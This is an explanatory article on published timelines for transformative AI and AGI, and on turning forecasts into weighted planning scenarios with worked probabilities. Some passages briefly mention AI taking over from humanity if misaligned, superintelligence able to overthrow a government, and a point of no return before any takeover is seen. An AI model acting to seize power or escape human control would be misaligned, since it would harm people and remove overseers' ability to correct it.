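# Planning under uncertain timelines for transformative AI: building weighted scenarios and using them

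## What is being forecast and what forecasters say in late 2026

An AI timeline is a forecast of how long artificial intelligence will take to reach a specified level of ability or have a specified effect on the world. Researchers, AI companies and forecasting platforms publish timelines, and other people use them for decisions they must make before the outcome is certain, such as whether to begin a six-year course of study, how much to save for old age, or which laws to draft first. In late 2026, the published dates range from 2027 to after 2050.

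A complete timeline has a milestone, which is a precisely defined event, and a probability distribution over the dates when that event might happen. Many public statements include neither. Someone who hears "AGI by 2030" has to guess what would count as AGI and whether the speaker thinks it is possible, probable or almost certain by then.

### Naming the milestone

The investor Nathan Benaich ends the predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that Benaich does not define the term, so it is unclear what would make the prediction right or wrong a year later.

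Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people at most cognitive work. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in early 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that a *Nature* article that February already counted the best systems of the time as AGI. Ord would set the bar a bit higher, but thinks the term is still useful. He compares it to hikers in a valley describing part of the route above them as "inside the cloud", a good description from a distance that becomes hard to apply only once they reach the mist.

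The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition. It reports on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry figures and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. However, a footnote to the same post instead sets the higher bar of top human performance.

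The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a sequence of narrower events will happen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would keep the AI and let its human software engineers go. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the same idea applied to research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) dates its arrival to roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. After that comes top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Many writers call something close to this "superintelligence".

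The definitions of AC and SAR both use a trade that a company would be willing to make, so the forecasters don't have to list tasks one by one. But no company is likely to make the trade just to find out whether AC or SAR has arrived, so even in hindsight people will have to judge the date.

Transformative AI is a different kind of milestone, defined by its effects on the world. It means AI that changes civilisation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Ord's tests include whether AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its goals conflicted with ours), whether it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and whether it has doubled the worldwide pace of technological progress. Ord prefers this threshold for planning because most plans should produce results before the world reaches it, and plans that take longer will probably be badly disrupted.

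These events can lie years apart, so two people who name the same year may have quite different events in mind. A company could have an Automated Coder running in its own data centres while most offices work much as before. Tyler Cowen, in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, describes people at Anthropic who expect society to rebuild its institutions around AI within a year or two, and he thinks they are very wrong. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, discuss a still later milestone, "self-sufficient AI", which could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never come. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, adds the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and notes that this could pass well before anyone sees an AI takeover.

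### Reading a distribution over dates

The following example forecast is only an illustration and doesn't represent a consensus. It starts on 1 January 2027 and gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, a 25% chance from 2030 to 2034, and a 25% chance later.

The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely, which in this example is the end of 2029. The survival probability is the chance that the milestone has not arrived by a given date. If F(t) is the chance of arrival by date t, the survival probability is 1 − F(t), which here is 50% at the end of 2029 and 25% at the end of 2034.

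The mode is the single most likely year. If the blocks are divided evenly into years, 2027, 2028 and 2029 each hold about 17%, and each year from 2030 to 2034 holds 5%. The mode is therefore one of the first three years, which is earlier than the median. Most timelines have this skew, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but can always arrive later than expected.

The tails are the unlikely early and late ends of the distribution. A common way to describe the range between them is the 80% interval, which runs from the date by which arrival is 10% likely to the date by which it is 90% likely. With the same even division, the interval in the example starts around August 2027. It ends sometime after 2034, but the three blocks alone are not enough to determine the date.

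These numbers can differ widely within a single forecast. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By Ord's reading for Forethought, its mode was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates. The title of *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) also referred to the mode at the time of publication. Their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added that November after readers had taken 2027 for the date they expected.

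Forecasters also report intervals that cover different amounts of probability. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and LEAP give quartiles, the dates by which arrival is 25% and 75% likely, so half of the probability lies outside that range. Ord gives an 80% interval, which would be wider than a quartile range even if the underlying beliefs were identical.

### Where the forecasts stand

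In November 2026 a report from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, prompted a round of forecast revisions. METR's staff had spent three months inside Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

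All the forecasters on that team now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. For Kokotajlo, at least, "probably" falls well short of "almost certainly". In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion with the researcher Ege Erdil hosted by Patel (2026), he called the full automation of AI research only slightly more likely than not in 2027 and allowed that it could come in 2028 or 2029.

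Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, estimates a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

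Others give later dates. Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. About 1,900 people on the forecasting platform Metaculus have forecast when the first "general AI system" will arrive, and their median was November 2030 in a snapshot from no later than October 2026. The LEAP experts give the latest date.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or probability | Conditions |
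|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Christiano, in Patel | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | No slowing down |
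| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | None stated |
| Metaculus | 2026, by October | First "weakly general" AI | Median September 2027; quartiles September 2026 and November 2029 | None stated |
| Metaculus | 2026, by October | First "general" AI | Median November 2030; quartiles March 2028 and October 2036 | None stated |
| Ord, for Forethought | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead | None stated |
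| Erdil, in Patel | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | Median 2050; quartiles 2039 and 2065 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The LEAP condition makes the forecast dates noticeably earlier. The institute first asked experts for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. The experts then gave dates assuming this happens, and their median date was 2050. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2039 drops from 25% to about 20%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which a straight line between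 the published figures puts in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because each figure is a median across respondents, and no single expert necessarily holds all of them.

The LEAP experts answered about six months before METR's report, and the Ord and Metaculus figures also predate it. Some of these people would surely answer differently now, especially since progress over the last 18 months was faster than most groups of forecasters had expected, as Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

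### What definitions can explain

Differing definitions account for some of the spread in forecasts. The best evidence comes from forecasters who date more than one milestone. On Metaculus, the medians for "weakly general" and "general" AI are just over three years apart, and many of the same people presumably answered both questions. A smaller group on the platform expects 28 months between a weak AGI and the first superintelligence, with quartiles of about 8 months and nearly 10 years.

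Definitions explain much less of the gap of more than two decades between the AI Futures Project and LEAP. LEAP's AGI requires less ability, since it has to beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks, while the AI Futures Project's TED-AI has to beat top experts at virtually everything. This difference alone would make LEAP's date earlier, but it is later.

The LEAP question pushes its date back by requiring that the system be on sale, that it meet the cost limit, and that most of the panel accept that it exists. A laboratory could have such a system for some time before all three were true. The AI Futures forecasts also exclude any world in which governments or companies deliberately slow development, whereas the LEAP experts could allow for that in their answers. It seems reasonable to attribute several years of the gap between the forecasts to these differences. Explaining a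 twenty-year gap would take a very slow route from laboratory to market or a very long pause, and an expert who expects either of those disagrees substantively with the AI Futures Project anyway.

Forecasters still disagree when they answer the same question. Patel asked Erdil and Kokotajlo how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that progress becomes much faster than before.) Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. In 2023, Erdil, Kokotajlo and Cotra had each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were also far apart.

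*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions, roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Ord similarly notes that the three medians in the 2023 forecasts differ a lot, but the distributions are so wide that they largely overlap.

### The case for AI speeding up AI research

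Erdil attributes the disagreement with Kokotajlo to one idea, the software-only singularity. In this scenario, computing power and real (non-synthetic) data stay fixed, but better AI systems use them more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better systems. If each round of improvement makes the next one easy enough, the loop could run through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fizzles out, and fit about ten years of progress into six months. Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

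The argument for Kokotajlo's side begins with signs that the loop has already started. Patel cites METR's estimate and Anthropic's own figures, in which Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over one summer.

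The next step in the argument compares AI research with mathematics. Within three years, AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems that carry a million-dollar award. It did best where a computer or a proof could check the answer. Critics, including Ord, reply that solving well-posed problems leaves out a large part of mathematics, such as asking powerful questions and opening new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that it matters much less for machine learning. Mathematicians want understanding, and solving conjectures is only a means to it, whereas AI companies want cheaper training or smarter models. They can measure both, and they don't need a theory of why a method works. Running thousands of well-defined experiments is therefore a very good way to improve a language model.

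The argument also depends on advances in AI research leading to improvements in other fields. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that learning methods tend to generalise. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for general text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and those models proved useful in many other fields. Some critics object that progress depends on data. Patel responds with a study of training data from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better architectures did. But the data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers filtered it more cleverly and found better ways to generate synthetic text, and an automated researcher could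 take over that work.

Lifland and colleagues extend several trends to estimate when SAR will arrive. Recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, points to between July and September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles points to late 2027, and staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. These extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation itself. The group's full model includes that feedback, and its median is February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate.

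The close agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because most of them draw on measurements from one company, and one relies heavily on what staff say about their own productivity. The group's earlier forecasts had a different weakness, which was their reliance on METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes 50% of the time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used a stricter version that requires 80%. Lifland and colleagues later conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

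### The case for slower arrival

The most useful criticism of the November forecasts comes from *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli had largely accepted METR's findings at first, and mainly disputes their relevance. METR measured how fast AI is taking over AI research. Many people with long timelines could accept those findings and still doubt the step from SAR to TED-AI, because they expect something outside the laboratory to delay it. A superhuman AI researcher might still need to collect data on how people litigate, run hospitals or manage building sites, and that data accumulates only as fast as people do those things. The METR report contains no evidence for or against this.

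Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a large part of the explanation, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power for experiments as they become more productive. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, one model that Tadepalli cites implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even if AI's contribution did not change.

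In informal polls at Anthropic, employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a factor of 7 would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental computing power, than give up frontier AI. Few researchers would agree to that. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trades, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to keep frontier AI. That implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times for each researcher and only 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress.

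The OpenAI figure probably understates the effect, because the survey compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that still helps researchers a good deal. Tadepalli also expects the true number to be higher. Even so, the two explanations account for part of the speedup. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives about 1.4, which is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but well below its central estimate of 2. If these numbers are right, AI is contributing less than the AI Futures Project believes, but progress has still sped up.

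Other sceptics doubt that faster research will produce anything radically new. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) fully expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run thousands of chips together, which would make experiments far easier. But Lambert does not think the resulting models would be dramatically different in kind, and suspects that researchers whose engineering has sped up are mistaking this for faster progress in ideas. Limits on the growth of computing power would add to the delay.

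An older disagreement is about what transformation consists of. *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, compares the views of two of its researchers, whose timelines for key milestones differed by factors of two or three. They discussed whether change will come mainly from superhuman researchers or from the automation of everyday cognitive and physical work. Moravec's paradox is an obstacle to the second route. It is the observation that machines are often bad at what people find easy, such as common sense and handling objects, and good at what people find hard. Someone who expects the second route will revise their forecast less in response to news from inside an AI laboratory. Erdil's predictions for the end of 2027 fit that outlook but are still ambitious: AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly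 human speed.

Both camps can cite the same systems as evidence. Patel remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but still cannot do a video editor's job. Sceptics see a bottleneck here, since years of progress have not produced a system that can do an ordinary office job. Patel instead compares GPT-6 with GPT-3, which it beats at practically everything, and claims that automated research would produce another advance of that size in a single year. The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research now looks strong, though the size of the speedup is in doubt. It is much less certain that the speedup will carry over to work that computers can't easily check, and disagreement about this is probably the main reason some people have timelines of two years and others fifteen. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between 20% and something over 50% was not huge, and that either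 probability is high enough to justify planning.

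## Turning a forecast into weighted scenarios

A separate probability for every year until 2100 is more detail than most plans can use. It is easier to work with a few scenarios, each covering a range of dates and carrying a weight, which is the probability that the milestone will arrive in that range. Building such a set takes five steps:

1. Choose the milestone that would disrupt this particular plan.
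2. Take one forecaster's distribution for that milestone, or mix several.
3. Cut the distribution into three to five ranges that do not overlap and together cover everything, including "never".
4. Describe the world in each range: who leads AI development, how fast it moves and what state institutions are in.
5. Check that the weights sum to one and match the distribution.

### Choosing the milestone

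The best milestone for a plan is the event after which the plan would stop making sense. For someone about to pay for two years of training as a programmer, that may be the Automated Coder. A civil servant drafting rules for AI laboratories probably cares more about the Superhuman AI Researcher, because the rules should be in force before a laboratory hands its research over to AI. Someone saving for retirement can ignore both until they affect wages, prices or investment returns, so transformative AI is a better milestone.

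Often nobody has forecast the event a planner needs, so the planner has to take a forecast of a closely related event and add a lag. Forecasters do this too. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that in April 2025 Eli Lifland had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder and simply added a year to get his median for AGI.

Even a short lag between the arrival of transformative AI and its effect on a plan matters when much of the probability falls in the next few years. The example forecast gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 25% in 2030 to 2034 and 25% later. Suppose an industry changes so slowly that a plan made in it would not fail until two years after transformative AI arrives. For the plan to fail by the end of 2029, transformative AI would have to arrive by the end of 2027. The yearly chances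 worked out below give the plan about a 21% chance of failing by the end of 2029, 46% in 2030 to 2034 and 33% later.

### Mixing several forecasters

A planner who has no strong reason to trust one forecaster over the others can average their probabilities at each date. If F₁(t) and F₂(t) are two forecasters' probabilities that transformative AI arrives by date t, and the first gets weight w, the combined probability is w·F₁(t) + (1 − w)·F₂(t).

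Averaging forecasters' median dates gives a very different answer from mixing their distributions. If a fast forecaster has a median in spring 2028 and a slow one has a median in spring 2048 (the two variants below), the average of the medians is 2038. But a mixture that weights them equally reaches 50% in autumn 2031 and about 62% by 2038. It reaches 50% that early because the fast forecaster puts so much probability on the next few years that little is needed from the slow one.

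Ord complains in his essay for Forethought that people often treat timelines as a debate and pick winners, although substantial disagreement remains even as everyone's forecasts get shorter. A weighted mixture of forecasts preserves that disagreement. The same technique works within a single forecast. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each put weights on three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, and their model combined the results.

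Track records are one reason to weight forecasters unequally. Todd scored several groups against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. The worst miss was in mathematics, where more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one such problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

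That is a good reason to shift the slower groups' dates earlier, though probably not to ignore them. The record covers only 18 months, and Todd traces many of his own misses to a single question, whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Forecasters who got that wrong would have been wrong about many benchmarks at once. Most of them were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Someone whose plan depends on the wider economy therefore has less reason to discount the slow forecasts than someone whose plan depends on events inside a laboratory.

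### Cutting the distribution into ranges

Benjamin Todd, who wrote that review and co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described a useful set of three scenarios in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours:

- People at the leading AI companies are right, and they have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years. AI then improves AI, and AGI follows in perhaps 2030, or even 2028 or 2029.
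- The same thing happens, but those people have overlooked some bottlenecks. Growth in computing power slows a little, and the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s.
- The current approach runs out fairly soon, further scaling becomes too expensive, and AI reaches a plateau that could last several decades.

Todd estimates that in the first scenario, a company with an automated researcher could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million copies on existing chips, making the AI research workforce about 1,000 times larger. Computing power would still limit their experiments, but he cites Forethought's estimate that five years of progress could plausibly happen in one.

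Todd gives no weights and tells people to begin by asking how likely they think each scenario is. To answer that, they need exact boundaries for each one. Qureshi (2026), who conducted the interview, summarises the earliest scenario as "AGI by 2029", which leaves out the year Todd mentioned first. There is also a gap between the second and third scenarios. AGI arriving in 2039 after a five-year stall would be too late for the second and early for the third. The second scenario also gives a date for the automated researcher but not for AGI.

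The example forecast solves these problems by using one milestone, transformative AI, and dividing the timeline at the end of 2029 and the end of 2034. The three resulting ranges correspond roughly to Todd's scenarios, although an arrival in 2030 now falls in the middle one. The last range includes the possibility that transformative AI never arrives.

Three ranges are enough for many plans. It makes sense to split a range if the planner would act differently in its two parts, and to merge two ranges if the planner would act the same in both. A 25-year-old with a pension who hopes to retire in the 2060s might split the last range at 2050, because arrival in 2036 would affect those plans very differently from arrival in 2070.

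### Describing each world

The date of arrival is also evidence about the world in which AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes three worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It compares how much good people could do in each, leaving aside how likely each is.

| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
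|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely one of today's leading US laboratories | Probably the US, with a substantial chance of China; perhaps newer companies or a government project | The US and China about equally likely |
| Pace after automation | Rapid, and driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| Institutions | Much as in early 2026, with little use of AI in government or outside the software industry and no binding international agreements | Nearly a decade of experience with AI at the early-2026 level or above | AI deeply integrated into the economy, and 20 more years of work on AI safety |

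Forethought expects a slower pace in worlds where transformative AI arrives later, for two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. The faster of these feedback loops are likely to be automated first, so an early arrival probably means that software is driving progress. Second, if each improvement in AI is harder than expected, both the arrival and whatever follows it will take longer.

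Taken literally, these scenarios overlap, since anything that happens by 2027 has also happened by 2035, so they need adjusting before they can be weighted. One fix is to set the boundaries halfway between the dates, at the end of 2031 and the end of 2040. The example forecast would then give the three scenarios weights of about 62%, 17% and 21%. These figures are for transformative AI, and automated research would probably come first, so the earliest scenario should get somewhat more weight.

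The descriptions also have to be internally consistent. To build scenarios for policymakers, the think tank Centre for Future Generations reduced 25 possible drivers to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international safety agreement exists. Nine questions allow 512 combinations. The team ruled out those containing pairs or triplets of answers that clashed. For instance, it excluded futures in which one developer is a year ahead of all others, the US leads China by less than a year, and there is no international agreement. It then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical futures.

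Checking pairs of answers is a quick way to find contradictions in any description. But the Centre also discarded some futures it considered plausible, because others mattered more to policymakers. In one of these, powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. Leaving out plausible futures is reasonable when the aim is to prompt discussion, but the probabilities of the remaining scenarios should then add up to less than 100%.

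### The example forecast year by year

The weights 50/25/25 do not show how the probability is spread within each range. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, which is the chance that transformative AI arrives during a year if it has not arrived before. If the hazard rate is h, the survival probability is multiplied by (1 − h) each year.

Survival falls from 100% to 50% between the start of 2027 and the end of 2029, so (1 − h)³ = 0.5 and the annual hazard h is about 21%. It falls from 50% to 25% over the five years from 2030 to 2034, so (1 − h)⁵ = 0.5 and h is about 13%. The weights don't determine h after 2034, so the example assumes 3% a year.

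| Year | Yearly chance if not yet arrived | Probability of arrival in this period | Survival probability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 21% | 20.6% | 79.4% |
| 2028 | 21% | 16.4% | 63.0% |
| 2029 | 21% | 13.0% | 50.0% |
| 2030 | 13% | 6.5% | 43.5% |
| 2031 | 13% | 5.6% | 37.9% |
| 2032 | 13% | 4.9% | 33.0% |
| 2033 | 13% | 4.3% | 28.7% |
| 2034 | 13% | 3.7% | 25.0% |
| 2035–2049 | 3% | 9.2% | 15.8% |
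| 2050 onwards | 3% | 15.8% | — |

The 80% interval runs from mid-2027, when the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived falls to 90%, to about 2065, when it falls to 10%. The interval starts slightly earlier than with an even split, because transformative AI is less likely to have already arrived by January 2027 than by December 2029.

One reason the yearly chance of AGI falls even as AI gets better is that chip production limits the growth of computing power. Wiblin (2026) notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the world's available computing power has been tripling every year, while the stock of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20%. The AI industry has been making up part of the difference by taking chips that would have gone into phones, games and other computers. By 2030 it will be using a huge fraction of all chips, so this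 source of growth will be running out. If AGI has not arrived by then, Wiblin expects progress to slow unless something new turns up.

The yearly chance would also fall without any change in the physical world. Suppose a planner is equally unsure between a fast view, with a 40% chance each year, and a slow view, with 3%. The combined chance for 2027 is 21.5%. If transformative AI has not arrived by the start of 2035, the fast view is almost certainly wrong, and the combined chance for that year is just under 4%. The yearly chance under each view is the same as before, but the combined chance has fallen because eight years without transformative AI are strong evidence for the slow view.

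The 3% a year is still a guess, and the end of the interval depends heavily on it. At 5% a year after 2034, the interval would end in late 2052, and at 2% it would end in 2080. Neither change affects the median or the three weights. A constant 3% a year also leaves only about a 3% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2100, so anyone who thinks there is a serious chance it never arrives would need a lower rate.

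The constant 21% is just as open to question, because it makes 2027 the most likely single year, which some people will find too early. Yearly chances of 10%, 20% and 31% would also give a 50% chance by the end of 2029, but would make 2029 the most likely year. The difference hardly matters for a five-year plan, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to finish a degree in 2028.

### Two variants

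Few readers will agree with 50/25/25 exactly, and the published forecasts disagree with one another. Two variants show how much the numbers change under other views. Both keep the 3% yearly chance after 2034.

| Weights: by end of 2029 / 2030–34 / later | Yearly chance to end of 2029 | Yearly chance 2030–34 | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/10/10 | 42% | 13% | Spring 2028 | March 2027 to end of 2034 |
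| 50/25/25 (the example forecast) | 21% | 13% | End of 2029 | Mid-2027 to about 2065 |
| 10/15/75 | 3.5% | 3.6% | About 2048 | End of 2029 to about 2101 |

The 80/10/10 variant is close to the AI Futures Project's view. It gives transformative AI a 42% chance of arriving before 2028, within the 35% to 65% range that Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI.

The 10/15/75 variant has a median close to those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, but the panel's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Without that condition, the experts give AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, compared with 36% for transformative AI in the variant. The variant is therefore too fast as a summary of the panel's AGI forecast.

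The variant's forecast fits much better with another question from the same survey. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI will be in 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI will be comparable to agriculture, a "technology of the millennium", and an 11% chance that it will reach the level above. The total, 35%, is almost the same as the variant's probability of transformative AI. This is arguably the fairer comparison, since both measures concern effects on society. The answers also suggest that many experts think AI could transform society before it meets the panel's strict definition of AGI.

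The variants are for testing the plan under each set of weights. If the best choice is the same under all three, there is little reason to keep refining the forecast.

### Stories that pass for forecasts

A narrative scenario describes one course of events in detail. *AI 2027* is the best-known example, and Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that being concrete meant depicting only one of many possible futures. They wrote a second ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so having two endings does not mean that each has a 50% chance.

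Many readers took the story for a forecast anyway. The AI Futures Project lists articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and elsewhere that made at least one of two mistakes. They implied that the group had been confident AGI would arrive in 2027, or they compared the group's old most likely year with a new figure closer to a median. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 when *AI 2027* came out. By January 2026 it had moved to the start of 2035, a delay of three or four years. Anyone who started from 2027 would have seen a delay of about eight years.

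Stories are still useful for working out how one event might lead to another, and they can be quite accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years to 2026 could almost pass for a history of them. But a story can't provide the probability of everything it leaves out.

A related mistake is to overestimate the probability of a detailed scenario. Each added fact makes a scenario easier to picture and so more convincing, but it can only make the scenario less likely. The example forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2029. If that happens, there might be an 80% chance that an American company gets there first, a 75% chance, given that, that no binding international agreement exists, and a 70% chance, given both, that software improvements drive most of the progress. The full story would then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75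 × 0.7, or 21%. The 50% applies to the range of dates, and the details only describe what is typical within that range.

Leaving out the late scenario is harder to notice, because the remaining weights can still sum to one. Dropping the last range from the example forecast and scaling up the other two turns 50/25/25 into 67/33, which adds 17 percentage points to the early scenario without any new evidence. Even the 80/10/10 variant keeps a 10% chance of arrival after 2034. Wiblin, whose timeline shortened by about a year in 2026, still sees a very real chance of a slower path that lasts until the mid-2030s.

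Mixing milestones can also produce a set of weights that looks complete. On Metaculus there is a 50% chance of "weakly general" AI by September 2027 and a 75% chance that "general" AI comes after March 2028. Using the first figure as the early weight and the second as the late weight gives 125%, before counting the months between. The error is obvious here because the total exceeds 100%, but it would have been easy to miss if the two figures had added up to 90%, leaving a plausible 10% for the middle. The only reliable safeguard is to write the milestone next to every number before combining them.

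### Where a deliberate slowdown goes

Lifland and colleagues leave a deliberate slowdown out of their November estimates, although in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A planner who copies their numbers without adjusting them gives a slowdown zero probability.

To correct this, suppose there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that starts in time and delays transformative AI beyond 2034. The 80/10/10 variant then becomes the forecast for worlds without that slowdown, and multiplying its weights by 0.8 gives 64%, 8% and 8%. The remaining 20% goes in the last range, because arrival would be after 2034, so the weights become 64/8/28. The median moves only from spring to autumn 2028, but the late scenario's weight nearly triples.

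The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether progress is fast or slow. Governments may be more willing to act when progress alarms them, in which case more of the 20% should come out of the early scenario. But if transformative AI is only months away, they may not have time to agree on a slowdown. A planner could reasonably adjust in either direction.

The 20% is only for illustration, but a slowdown is now a serious enough possibility to include. Wiblin reports that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for an international effort to build the tools needed to manage the speed of AI development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they want the ability to coordinate a pause, though that is far short of agreeing to one.

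A slowdown scenario belongs in the range when transformative AI arrives after the delay, which is not always the last range. A six-month pause in 2027 might leave the arrival before 2030, while a two-year pause starting in 2028 would probably push it into the early 2030s. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which would move it from the middle range to the last. The AI Futures Project presents this scenario as a recommendation. It can help planners picture a slowdown, but it includes no probability for one.

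Within the last range, the slowdown is worth separating from a stall, in which progress slows because money, computing power, data or ideas run short. Transformative AI may arrive equally late in both, but in a stall AI companies would probably lose value and nobody would know how to build much better systems. In a slowdown, companies might know how to build them and be waiting for permission. If the agreement then collapsed, transformative AI could arrive within a year or two, so a steady 3% a year describes that branch poorly.

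## How AI progress could stall, and how likely that is

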